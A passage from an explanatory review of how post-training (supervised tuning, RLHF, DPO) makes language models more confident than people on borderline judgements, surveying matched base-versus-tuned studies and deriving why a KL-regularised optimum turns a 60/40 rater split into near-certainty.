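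Several studies have run part of this test, though mostly on tuned models. Riedler and colleagues compared the entropy of models' answers with two measures of human uncertainty, the entropy of annotators' labels and their lack of confidence in those labels. Across both measures, the median rank correlation was 0.235 when models judged entailment from text and 0.147 when they judged it from images. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports correlations between 0.20 and 0.24 for four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the emotions that people see in short texts. A smaller model trained specifically for the task reached 0.47, so the disagreement was more predictable than the general-purpose models' results suggested. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations for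 some measures of entropy, even though the models and the human groups rarely preferred the same answer. A model's spread can therefore contain information about disagreement even when its leading verdict is wrong.

A more direct check on base models is to specify a distribution in the prompt and measure how closely the model matches it. The target must not be flat, since a model that merely spreads its probability evenly would pass. The number-choice results therefore can't answer the objection, because the correct distribution there was even. Jang and colleagues asked three base models to choose between two answers with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. A flat distribution would miss this target by 0.20, and the base models missed it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.15. With five options and a target of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a flat distribution would miss by 0.30, and the same models missed by 0.30,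 0.32 and 0.36. So the base models followed the prompt when there were two options, as in the ambulance case, but did no better than a flat distribution when there were five. Even a model that can follow percentages in a prompt may not be able to reproduce a split that it has to infer from its training text.

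## What matched comparisons of base and tuned models found

Tuning can destroy a model's match with human disagreement only if the base model had one. ChaosNLI is a demanding test of whether base models do, because its items don't state how the hundred annotators split.

### How close base models come to people

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three base models from the Llama 3.1 family and three from Mistral's on ChaosNLI. They presented each item as a multiple-choice question and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer letters and the distribution of human labels.

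All six models came closer to the human labels than chance, and closer than the older models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, a pattern that Nie and colleagues had not found. Madaan's team also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and found that their divergence from the human labels fell steadily as they processed more text. This fits the argument that pretraining rewards a model for reproducing distributions. But the best models were still much further from the human labels than one group of people is from another.

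A model can beat chance without knowing anything about individual items. If "neutral" is the most common label overall, giving every item the same slight preference for "neutral" beats an even split. The larger models clearly did more than this. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, chose the majority label on 70% of the MNLI items and 67% of the SNLI items, where guessing gets 33%. But, as with Hu and colleagues' scores, picking the majority label more often can lower the divergence by itself. Madaan and colleagues plotted accuracy against human disagreement and found that the largest model's accuracy fell as disagreement rose. They didn't plot the model's own spread against human disagreement, so their results don't fully answer the noise objection.

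The largest model's mistakes did fall where people disagree. The researchers examined 40 MNLI items that it had labeled wrongly and found some room for interpretation in every one. One example pairs the context that annexing Cuba is possible but the Cubans wouldn't like it with the statement that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of the hundred annotators, 69 chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. The model also chose neutral, which counts as an error.

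*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement in ChaosNLI to ambiguous reference: annotators had to decide for themselves whether the context and the statement referred to the same people and events. This has little to do with vague concepts, so a base model could do well on ChaosNLI because it handles ambiguous reference well, and still do badly on borderline cases such as ambulances and parachutes.

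*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) also has a human baseline but reports only tuned models. People and models labelled passages from the debates. With the most detailed set of labels, the divergence from the human labels was 0.47 for GPT-5 and between 0.48 and 0.50 for three open models, compared with 0.35 between one set of human labels and another and 0.69 for randomised answers. The human figure is high, since two large groups from the same population would produce nearly identical distributions. Each passage therefore probably had few labels, and chance accounts for some of the 0.35. An ensemble of models came closer to the human labels than any single model, at 0.39, presumably because the models disagreed with each other, which made up for some of the variation in answers that each of them lacked.

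### Base and tuned versions of the same model

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a new training method, but it also compares the ordinary base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used seven datasets, most of which record how people answered a question. They gave each model a description of the setting and the question, without examples. They renormalised the probabilities of the valid answers and measured their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution.

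The dataset closest to borderline cases is the Number Game. Players see a few numbers that belong to an unstated concept and judge whether another number belongs to it too. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people would probably accept 32, since all are powers of two, but they might disagree about 10, which is even but not a power of two. GlobalOQA contains survey questions about people's opinions in different countries. The table gives the divergences for these two datasets and for a task about random draws from an urn, which involves no human answers.

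| Dataset | Gemma 3 base | Gemma 3 tuned | Qwen3 base | Qwen3 tuned | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Game | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.131 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| GlobalOQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

Across the seven datasets and three model families, the average divergence was 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for tuned ones. Tuned models did worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues write that tuned models did worse on all the tasks, but their own figures show an exception for Llama on the urn task. Llama also had the smallest increase on the Number Game and GlobalOQA, so the size of the effect depends on the model family.

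These differences are large, but they don't show that the base models could identify which items divide people. The comparison doesn't include a flat distribution, which might have done just as well on the Number Game. If people split 80/20 on every item, for example, a flat distribution would score 0.05, about the same as the base models, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.

In the same invented example, a completely certain model would score 0.07 if it always gave the majority verdict and 0.42 if it always gave the minority verdict. To score 0.138, as the tuned Gemma did, it would have to give the minority verdict on about 18% of the items. Real splits vary from item to item, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that overconfidence in majority verdicts may not fully explain the tuned models' scores, and that some of the divergence comes from confidence in verdicts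 that most people reject.

The base models also assigned only about half of their probability to valid answers, while the tuned models assigned more than 90%. Renormalising discards the rest, so the base models' low divergence describes their answers only when they give a valid one.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, scores models on what individual people did. The researchers assembled Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript records a whole session, including the instructions and everything the participant saw and answered. In one experiment, participants had to say whether compounds existed as English words. The participant in the published example accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk",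 but also rejected "seaplane". For each response, the researchers computed the same penalty as in pretraining, based on the participant's actual response.

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and the base version had the lower penalty in almost every direct comparison. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. The average difference from the base version was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models, and 0.07 for models with added training on images. By the usual convention 0.2 is a small effect, so the tuned models were only slightly worse at predicting people, but the direction of the difference held across several prompt formats. "Instruction-tuned" here refers to the chat versions that developers release, which have usually had preference tuning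 as well.

In the one model family that the researchers followed over time, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so a decline in the base models does not explain the growth.

In Psych-201, a model predicts each response from everything earlier in the transcript, including the same participant's previous answers, so it can do well by picking up that person's habits. For example, a participant who has just rejected "seaplane" may reject most compounds. Psych-201 therefore doesn't measure spread on single items. A tuned model could lose to its base version because it is overconfident, adapts less to the person, or predicts the wrong answer.

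Further training can also make models more like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on an earlier collection of human experiments. This training improved its predictions on experiments it had not seen, with an average effect of 0.28. Whether further training makes models less like people therefore seems to depend on what the training rewards.

### Whether tuning only raises confidence

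If tuning only made a model more confident in its leading answer, the penalty would rise but that answer would not change. In the ambulance example, raising the probability of yes from 0.60 to 0.99 nearly triples the penalty. The leading answer still matches 60% of people, and sampled answers match people's answers more often than before.

Binz and colleagues used this reasoning to check whether greater determinism could explain their results. If it could, the tuned models should have predicted people's responses at least as accurately as the base models. They were less accurate, so tuning must also have changed some of the leading answers. The effect was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. For reasoning, the researchers suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that further training replaces them with correct answers. This is plausible, but they did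 not test it directly.

Sorensen and colleagues found something similar in a separate experiment, in which models predicted a single person's answers from a description and some earlier examples. They tried each tuned model with the base model's prompt and two chat-style prompts, and kept whichever worked best, so poor results are unlikely to be due to an unsuitable format. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, such as those with one correct answer, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

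In the Number Game, by contrast, the tuned versions predicted a single player's judgements correctly slightly more often than the base versions in all three model families, but two of the tuned versions had much higher penalties.

| Number Game, single players | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base penalty | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.705 | 1.80 |
| Qwen3 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.697 | 1.28 |
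| Llama 3.1 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.864 | 0.770 |

Tuning appears to have sharpened the predictions of Gemma and Qwen. Their leading answers stayed about as accurate as before, but their mistakes incurred much larger penalties. For Llama, tuning improved both measures.

A model that gave each of the two answers a probability of 0.50 would have a penalty of 0.693, and none of the base models did better than that. Their leading answers were right well over half the time, so they had some information about the players, and part of their penalty may come from probability on invalid answers. But on the task most like a judgement about a borderline case, the base versions of Gemma and Qwen beat the tuned ones mainly by avoiding confident mistakes, and these figures give little evidence that the base models' probabilities matched how often they were right.

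Tuning's effect on calibration also differed between model families. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 0.70 are right 70% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues measured this on five multiple-choice datasets. Tuning worsened calibration on all five for Gemma and Qwen but improved it on four for Llama, so tuned models are often overconfident, but not always.

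*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) compared the probabilities that base and tuned models give to plausible and implausible sentences, including pairs that differ only slightly. Instruction tuning sometimes reduced the models' sensitivity to plausibility but generally left it unchanged, which might seem to contradict the finding that tuning makes models less like people. In both base and tuned models, the probabilities tracked plausibility better than the models' answers to a direct question about it.

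However, this kind of test mainly measures whether a model ranks the more plausible sentence higher, and a model can do that while greatly exaggerating the difference. In an invented example, people accept a bicycle as a vehicle 80% of the time and a skateboard 40% of the time. A tuned model that gives 0.99 and 0.02 ranks them correctly but loses most of the disagreement. Kauf's result is good evidence that tuning usually preserves the ordering, but it doesn't rule out sharpening.

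### Variety among simulated people and repeated answers

Murthy and colleagues examined variety in the similarity task described earlier and in a task about colours. In the colour task, each person chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did this twice for each word. The researchers could then compare the distance between one person's two choices with the distance between different people's choices. If one person's choices are closer together than different people's, some of the differences between people are stable, as in the repeated tests of category judgements.

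The score for the colour task is larger when these distances differ more. People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. The models had to name colours by their numerical codes, for 199 words and 150 simulated people. According to a regression across the models, preference tuning lowered the score by 0.495. In the similarity task, it lowered the estimated probability that a simulated population had more than one concept by 0.079. Both effects were statistically significant, but the first is only about 3% of the human score, so most of the gap between models and people in the colour task must have another cause.

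The study also provides little evidence about base models. Four of its five pairs compare two tuned models, usually one with preference tuning and one without. The remaining pair was Llama 2 and its chat version, but the base model gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both tasks. They left another model, Tulu, out of the colour task for the same reason. The results therefore concern how preference tuning affects models that already follow instructions. Even among these models the pattern did not always hold, since the preference-tuned version of Gemma was not consistently less varied than its counterpart.

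In the similarity task, the simulated people agreed with one another about as often as real people do, or less often. But their answers didn't fall into stable groups as real people's answers do, and the clustering method rarely found more than one concept among them. Adding unrelated or scrambled sentences to the prompt increased the models' variety more than describing a person did, which also suggests that much of the variety was noise. Binz and colleagues also found that descriptions made little difference. When they added a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt, the effect on predictions of that person's responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

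Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, directly compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and found a much larger difference. Each version gave ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test that includes many common misconceptions. A program grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model.

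Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell which model was closer to people. An average of 9.26 groups means that the base model hardly ever gave the same answer twice. It seems unlikely that ten people asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds would give nine substantially different answers. The grouping also depends on wording, so two answers with the same content can be put in different groups. Many of the questions have a correct answer, and a model that always gives it hasn't lost any legitimate disagreement.

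The result also depends heavily on answer length. Liu's main comparison limited answers to 40 tokens. When the limit was 200 tokens, the tuned model's ten answers to each of 50 questions fell into 8.30 groups on average, not far below the base model's average with short answers. Some variety was still lost, since all ten answers fell into one group on 8% of these questions, compared with about 0% for the base model.

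Liu also tested intermediate versions of two models, which helps separate the effects of some training stages. For Mistral 7B, the average number of groups, used here as a measure of variety, fell from 9.28 in the base version to 8.63 after instruction tuning and 8.01 after preference tuning with DPO. Liu attributes the collapse into a single group to DPO, but each stage lowered the average by about the same amount, and the number of single-group questions rose only from 0 to 3 to 8 out of 200. For a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after instruction tuning, then rose back to 9.31 after DPO and reasoning training, which is not significantly different from the starting average.

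Sorensen and colleagues avoided one weakness of Liu's comparison by checking whether the varied answers were valid. They used 22 tasks with many acceptable answers, which a program could verify, and asked each model for 100 answers. With only a description of the task, the base models averaged 5.8 different valid answers and the tuned models 11.7. With three examples added to the prompt, the base models averaged 44.2 and the tuned models 20.7. The base models gave more varied valid answers than the tuned models only when the prompt showed them what counted as an answer. A comparison can therefore understate a base model's variety if it gives no examples, or overstate it if it counts invalid answers.

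### Vague words and pictures

The most direct evidence in favour of tuned models concerns quantifiers such as "few" and "many". In *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), 203 people used a slider to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many horses in the image" described a picture. The dataset has 20,300 ratings for 1,089 pictures, each showing 2 to 100 objects of one kind. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose gradually with the number of objects, while ratings for "few" and "a few" fell.

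The researchers then measured the probabilities that five models that take pictures as well as text assigned to the same statements. Two tuned LLaVA models matched people best, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54 depending on the quantifier. BLIP-2, which had no instruction tuning, had correlations between −0.19 and 0.14. Wong and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models generally align better with people.

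This conclusion depends mostly on the LLaVA models, because the other two tuned models did poorly. Molmo's correlation for "a lot of" was −0.21, and all of InstructBLIP's correlations were close to zero. InstructBLIP is the closest match in the study to a tuned BLIP-2, but the two use different language models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and the other with 13 billion. This comparison showed no clear benefit from tuning, since the correlations for "few" went from slightly negative to about zero and those for "many" from slightly positive to about zero. The LLaVA models may have done better because of their architecture or their training on pictures.

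VAQUUM tests whether how well a word fits changes gradually with the number of objects, which matters for vagueness. But the analysis averages the ratings, so it can't show whether models reproduce disagreement among people. An average of 50 for "many" could mean that everyone put the slider in the middle, or that half the people completely accepted the statement and half completely rejected it.

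Wong and colleagues also asked the models to rate the statements from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The LLaVA models and Molmo mostly chose ratings at one end of the scale or the other, even though the probabilities the LLaVA models gave the statements had changed gradually with the number of objects. A tuned model can therefore give gradually changing probabilities to statements containing a vague word and still give extreme ratings when asked. The experiment can't show that tuning made the ratings extreme, because BLIP-2 generally failed to answer with a number.

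### Comparisons that are still missing

Few of these studies test contested category membership. The Number Game comes closest, but its concepts are sets of numbers that players guess from examples. None of the matched comparisons above tested both versions of a model on whether a parachute is a vehicle or bookends are furniture and then compared the results with the known split in people's answers, although psychologists have collected such data since the 1970s.

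Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, came close to this with words for temperature. They tested RoBERTa, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words, after further training on the MNLI inference items. Given the premise that the living room was at 70 degrees, the model assigned a probability of 0.93 to the conclusion that the room was cool, 0.90 to warm, and 0.71 to hot. For a bedroom at 0 degrees, it assigned 0.96 to "cold" and 0.004 to "hot".

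Even after further training with a single correct label for each item, this model did not give all-or-nothing verdicts. Its probabilities changed gradually, but not always accurately. At 50 degrees Celsius, it leaned more towards "cold" than "hot". Misra and Rayz had no human verdicts for comparison and did not test a version of the model without the further training, so they couldn't measure what that training had changed.

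The range of models is narrow too. The matched pairs in the studies by Sorensen, Murthy and Liu all had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Binz and colleagues tested larger models, up to at least 72 billion parameters, but could not get base versions of the largest recent Qwen models. Outside researchers cannot test base versions of the leading closed models, so they cannot check how much of those models' confidence comes from tuning. The widening gap from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5 is a reason to suspect that the effect is at least as large in newer systems. But the results for Llama and Tulu show how much the effect can vary with how developers tune a model, and the closed models could fall inside or outside that range.

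## Why post-training turns a majority into near-certainty

Developers usually tune a model first on supervised examples, then on preferences, and often finally on tasks that a program can check. Supervised training makes a model more certain of its verdicts only if the examples favour one answer, but preference tuning can do so even when raters disagree and the training data accurately record how they split.

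### Supervised training on one answer or on many

Suppose a base model answers "yes" to the ambulance question with probability 0.60, and the instruction-tuning data contain the question once, with the reply "Yes". If *q* is the model's probability of yes, the penalty is −ln *q*, which falls from 0.51 at *q* = 0.60 to 0.01 at *q* = 0.99 and keeps falling until *q* reaches 1. Each training step raises the log odds of yes, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*, so the increases get smaller as *q* approaches 1 but remain positive.

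Now suppose the developers ask a hundred people and include every answer as a separate example. The no examples penalize a *q* close to 1, so the average penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, as in pretraining. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this kind of penalty a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. The same rule therefore leads to certainty in one case and a 60/40 split in the other because the data differ.

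Training on one reply per question can preserve disagreement if the people who reply are chosen at random. If a hundred questions about vehicles in parks each divide people 60/40 in favour of yes, and one randomly chosen person answers each, about 60 of the replies will be yes. A model that treats the questions alike will then learn a probability of about 0.60. If the developers instead use the majority verdict each time, all hundred replies will be yes and the model will learn 1.00. Written guidelines that lead every annotator to the same verdict have the same effect, as does using a single tuned model with one-sided verdicts to write all the replies. Even randomly sampled replies can produce certainty if the model sees them so often that it memorises each one.

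Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used supervised training on individual people's responses to three large surveys to train four small tuned models. They measured how often two answers to the same question matched, which happens 52% of the time for a 60/40 split. They then divided the model's rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. Before this training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys.

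The ratio doesn't measure whether the models favoured the right answers, since a 40/60 split has the same matching rate as a 60/40 one. But the result is good evidence that supervised training does not in itself destroy variety. Skobelev and colleagues also show that too little data can create overconfidence. Suppose the correct probability is 0.60, and one training run ends at 0.90 and another at 0.30. The two runs average 0.60, but their matching rates are 0.82 and 0.58, which average 0.70 instead of 0.52. A systematic error can outweigh this effect in either direction, and some of the study's small test models ended up too varied.

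### From votes to rewards

In preference tuning, raters choose between responses, and the *Bradley–Terry model* converts their choices into scores. It gives each response a reward *r*, and assumes that a rater prefers "yes" to "no" with probability

Pr(yes preferred) = e^(r(yes)) / (e^(r(yes)) + e^(r(no))).

If 60% of raters prefer yes, the difference between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and if 80% prefer it, the difference is about 1.39. Developers train the reward model with the same logarithmic penalty as before, so with enough votes it recovers the split accurately.

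The sharpening happens when the language model is then trained on these rewards. A reward difference of 0.41 could mean that 60 raters firmly prefer yes and 40 firmly prefer no, or that everyone finds yes very slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small advantage for yes.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that training without any restraint puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a 51/49 split.

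### The optimal policy for two answers

Developers restrain the model by penalising its KL divergence from the model they started with. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how much disagreement survives this penalty. Let *b* be the starting model's probability of yes, *q* the tuned model's probability, and β the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

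*q* r(yes) + (1 − *q*) r(no) − β[*q* ln(*q*/*b*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*))].

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *q* is zero:

r(yes) − r(no) − β[ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*))] = 0.

If *p* is the share of raters who prefer yes, the reward difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Substituting this and rearranging gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β).

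The optimal *policy* (a model's rule for choosing responses) gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times *p*^(1/β), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer that answer. DPO has the same optimum.

If the starting model and the raters both split 60/40 on the ambulance, both odds are 1.5. With β = 1, the tuned model's odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%. With β = 0.1, they are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86.5, a probability of about 98.9%. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

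The table shows the optimal probability of yes for a model that starts at 60%.

| Raters who prefer yes | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 2.5% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 51% | 61% | 69% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 69% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If the raters split evenly, the model keeps its starting distribution whatever the value of β. If most of them prefer "no", training can change the leading verdict, not just sharpen the distribution. Even with β = 1, the model rises above 60% when the raters agree with it, because training multiplies the model's existing odds by the raters' odds.

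Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so the exponent is β and a larger value means a weaker penalty. Anyone comparing values across papers needs to check which convention each uses.

Preference tuning also usually starts from a model that has already had instruction tuning. If instruction tuning had raised the probability of yes from 0.60 to 0.90, preference tuning with β = 0.1 and raters split 60/40 would raise it to 0.998.

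### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes the best possible policy, and actual training may stop well before reaching it. The formula also treats each question separately. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others.

The formula also assumes that the reward model recovers the true split. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that developers train reward models to predict the majority label, and remove or give less weight to items with high disagreement. If the reward model learns only that the majority preferred yes, a 60/40 vote has the same effect as a unanimous one. No finite difference in reward then fits the data exactly, and no value of β prevents the optimal policy from reaching certainty. The same happens if each comparison has only one rater and the model memorises it. If developers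 remove the ambulance question, the model has to generalise from easier cases, in which nearly all raters agreed.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether developers should keep the percentages depends on what they want from raters. When raters provide evidence about an objective fact, a majority vote is defensible because it cancels out individual mistakes. When they provide evidence about community standards, the percentage is more appropriate because the disagreement is part of what developers want to measure. How people use the word "vehicle" is closer to a community standard, so a majority label discards relevant information.

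But the percentages can be unreliable. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in their preference data, and that much of this is probably random noise. When disagreement is noise, favouring the majority makes the model more accurate. But the optimal policy applies the same exponent whether the minority answered by mistake or has a different concept of a vehicle.

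### Familiar text and decisive wording

The derivation also assumes that raters compare verdicts, but they compare whole responses, which also differ in length, tone and clarity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) investigates how reward models come to rely too heavily on incidental features of responses, and looks for the source in their training data. A 60/40 preference for a response that says yes may therefore partly reflect its layout.

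Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They model the reward as

r(*y*) = r_true(*y*) + α ln π₀(*y*) + noise,

where r_true is how useful response *y* really is, π₀(*y*) is the probability a base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the same optimisation raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If two responses are equally useful, any positive α makes the one that was already more probable more probable still. Typicality bias can therefore sharpen verdicts even when the raters have no preference between them.

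To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more probable under a base model. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

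With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 6.7, so a model that starts at 60% yes moves to 94% yes even if the raters are evenly split on the verdict. This is only an illustration, because the researchers estimated α from helpfulness ratings and average probabilities per token, while the formula needs rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale and probabilities of whole responses. The responses in each pair also had equal correctness ratings but may have differed in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a reasonable preference for clear text. The evidence supports the direction of the bias better than its size, and it concerns responses in general rather than verdicts on borderline cases.

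The two explanations predict different outcomes when the starting model and the raters favour different verdicts. If the model leans towards yes but most raters prefer no, majority preference pushes the model towards no, while typicality bias pushes it further towards yes. Matched data on such items could show which effect is stronger, but neither Slocum's team nor Zhang's collected any.

Raters may also prefer decisive wording. They might choose "Yes, an ambulance is a vehicle" over two paragraphs on the purpose of park rules, though none of these studies tests whether they do this on borderline cases. Such a preference could explain why tuned models stop saying "it depends", but not why they nearly always choose the same side. If the possible responses are a firm yes, a firm no and a hedge, and raters give both firm responses the same bonus, training would make the hedge rarer but leave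 the ratio of firm yes to firm no unchanged. A model could then answer firmly every time and still say yes only 60% of the time.

### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty because a single weight, β, controls both of its effects. The penalty equals the cross-entropy between the tuned and starting models minus the entropy of the tuned model. The cross-entropy term discourages responses that were improbable under the starting model, such as garbled text, and the entropy term rewards variety. A β small enough for the model to learn from raters also makes the reward for variety small. Removing the penalty altogether would make the loss of variety complete.

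Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy part its own weight, α (unrelated to the α for typicality bias). The optimal probability of an answer is then proportional to its starting probability raised to the power β/α, times *p*^(1/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. In the ambulance example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 1 gives odds of 1.5^1.1, or a probability of about 61%, instead of 98.9%.

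The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature, but it applies to whole responses. Raising the ordinary temperature makes improbable choices more likely at every token separately, and a few improbable tokens can ruin a long answer. Mistral 7B models trained with the new method, at ratios from 1 to 11, gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at raised temperatures on all nine combinations of measures. On six of the nine, the new method also did better than every alternative way of sampling from the DPO model.

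On hard grade-school mathematics problems, 128 attempts with the DPO model produced at least one correct answer 48.8% of the time. Raising its temperature increased this to 54.1%, and the new method reached 58.3%. DPO remained better on easy and medium problems. With a sampling rule that excludes very improbable tokens, the new method led on hard problems in only one of the two problem sets, and DPO led in the other.

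The calibration results are more relevant to verdicts. On two multiple-choice tests, DPO made an instruction-tuned model's probabilities less accurate. A higher α made them more accurate than the starting model's, while the share of correct answers stayed about the same. In another experiment, the models responded 32 times to each of 60 political statements. With a ratio of 2, their stances varied more than the DPO model's, and the text stayed coherent.

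None of these experiments compares the models' answers with the shares of people who hold each view, so they show that variety increased but not whether it reached the right amount. The theory also suggests that a ratio of 2 is far too low to match those shares. With β = 0.1, it would lower the ambulance verdict only from 98.9% to about 90%. A ratio of 11 would restore 60%, but in the experiments quality declined at high ratios, and the best results lay between ordinary tuning and proportional representation.

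### What observed models bear out

If preference tuning sharpens answers, they should become less varied at that stage. Jang and colleagues measured how closely OLMo-2 sampled from distributions stated in the prompt at each stage of training. Its average distance from five such distributions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised training, 0.411 after preference tuning with DPO and 0.442 after reasoning training. A model that always gave one of the most probable answers would score 0.54. The distance rose during preference tuning, as the theory predicts, but it rose nearly as much during supervised training.

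Preference tuning isn't necessary for the effect, either. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its tuning as supervised training without RLHF, went from 0.20 to 0.45. Additional training doesn't always cause the effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540, exactly what a model that always gave a most probable answer would score. These results fit the idea that the effect depends on the content of the training data and what the training rewards.

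Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, reached a similar conclusion with three versions of Olmo 3. They measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
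|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The supervised data for Think came from only two other models, while the data for Instruct came from a broader range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large loss of variety before preference tuning to this difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model and recovered some of the lost variety. Responses with similar text can also give different verdicts. On a set of contested questions, Think's responses became much more alike in meaning by this measure but still often contradicted one another.

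RL-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, mostly with checkable tasks, kept nearly all of the base model's variety. Reasoning training also had a small effect on OLMo-2. This is expected if rewards for correct mathematics and code affect borderline verdicts only indirectly. The effect can be large where there is one right answer. On grade-school mathematics, the same training reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

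The size of the predicted effect is much less certain than its direction. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts near-certainty wherever raters lean 60/40, yet OLMo-2 and Mistral did not always give the same answer. This could be because optimisation was incomplete, or because raters may never have voted on anything like this task.

A direct test would need the starting and tuned models' probabilities and the raters' votes on the same borderline cases. Tuning should change the model's log odds in proportion to the log odds of the raters' vote, with a slope of 1/β, and should leave its probabilities unchanged on cases that divide raters evenly. Training the same model with several values of β would show whether the slope changes as predicted. Slocum and colleagues varied the weight on entropy, and calibration improved as their theory predicts, but none of these studies has measured the slope.

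## How fine-tuning moves a concept's boundary

Fine-tuning can change a model's answer about the ambulance in two ways. If the base model leans towards yes, the tuned model may be almost certain of yes, or it may lean towards no. Only the switch to no changes which things the model classes as vehicles. Either change can move the model further from the human vote, so a distance such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't show which one happened.

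### One equation for two changes

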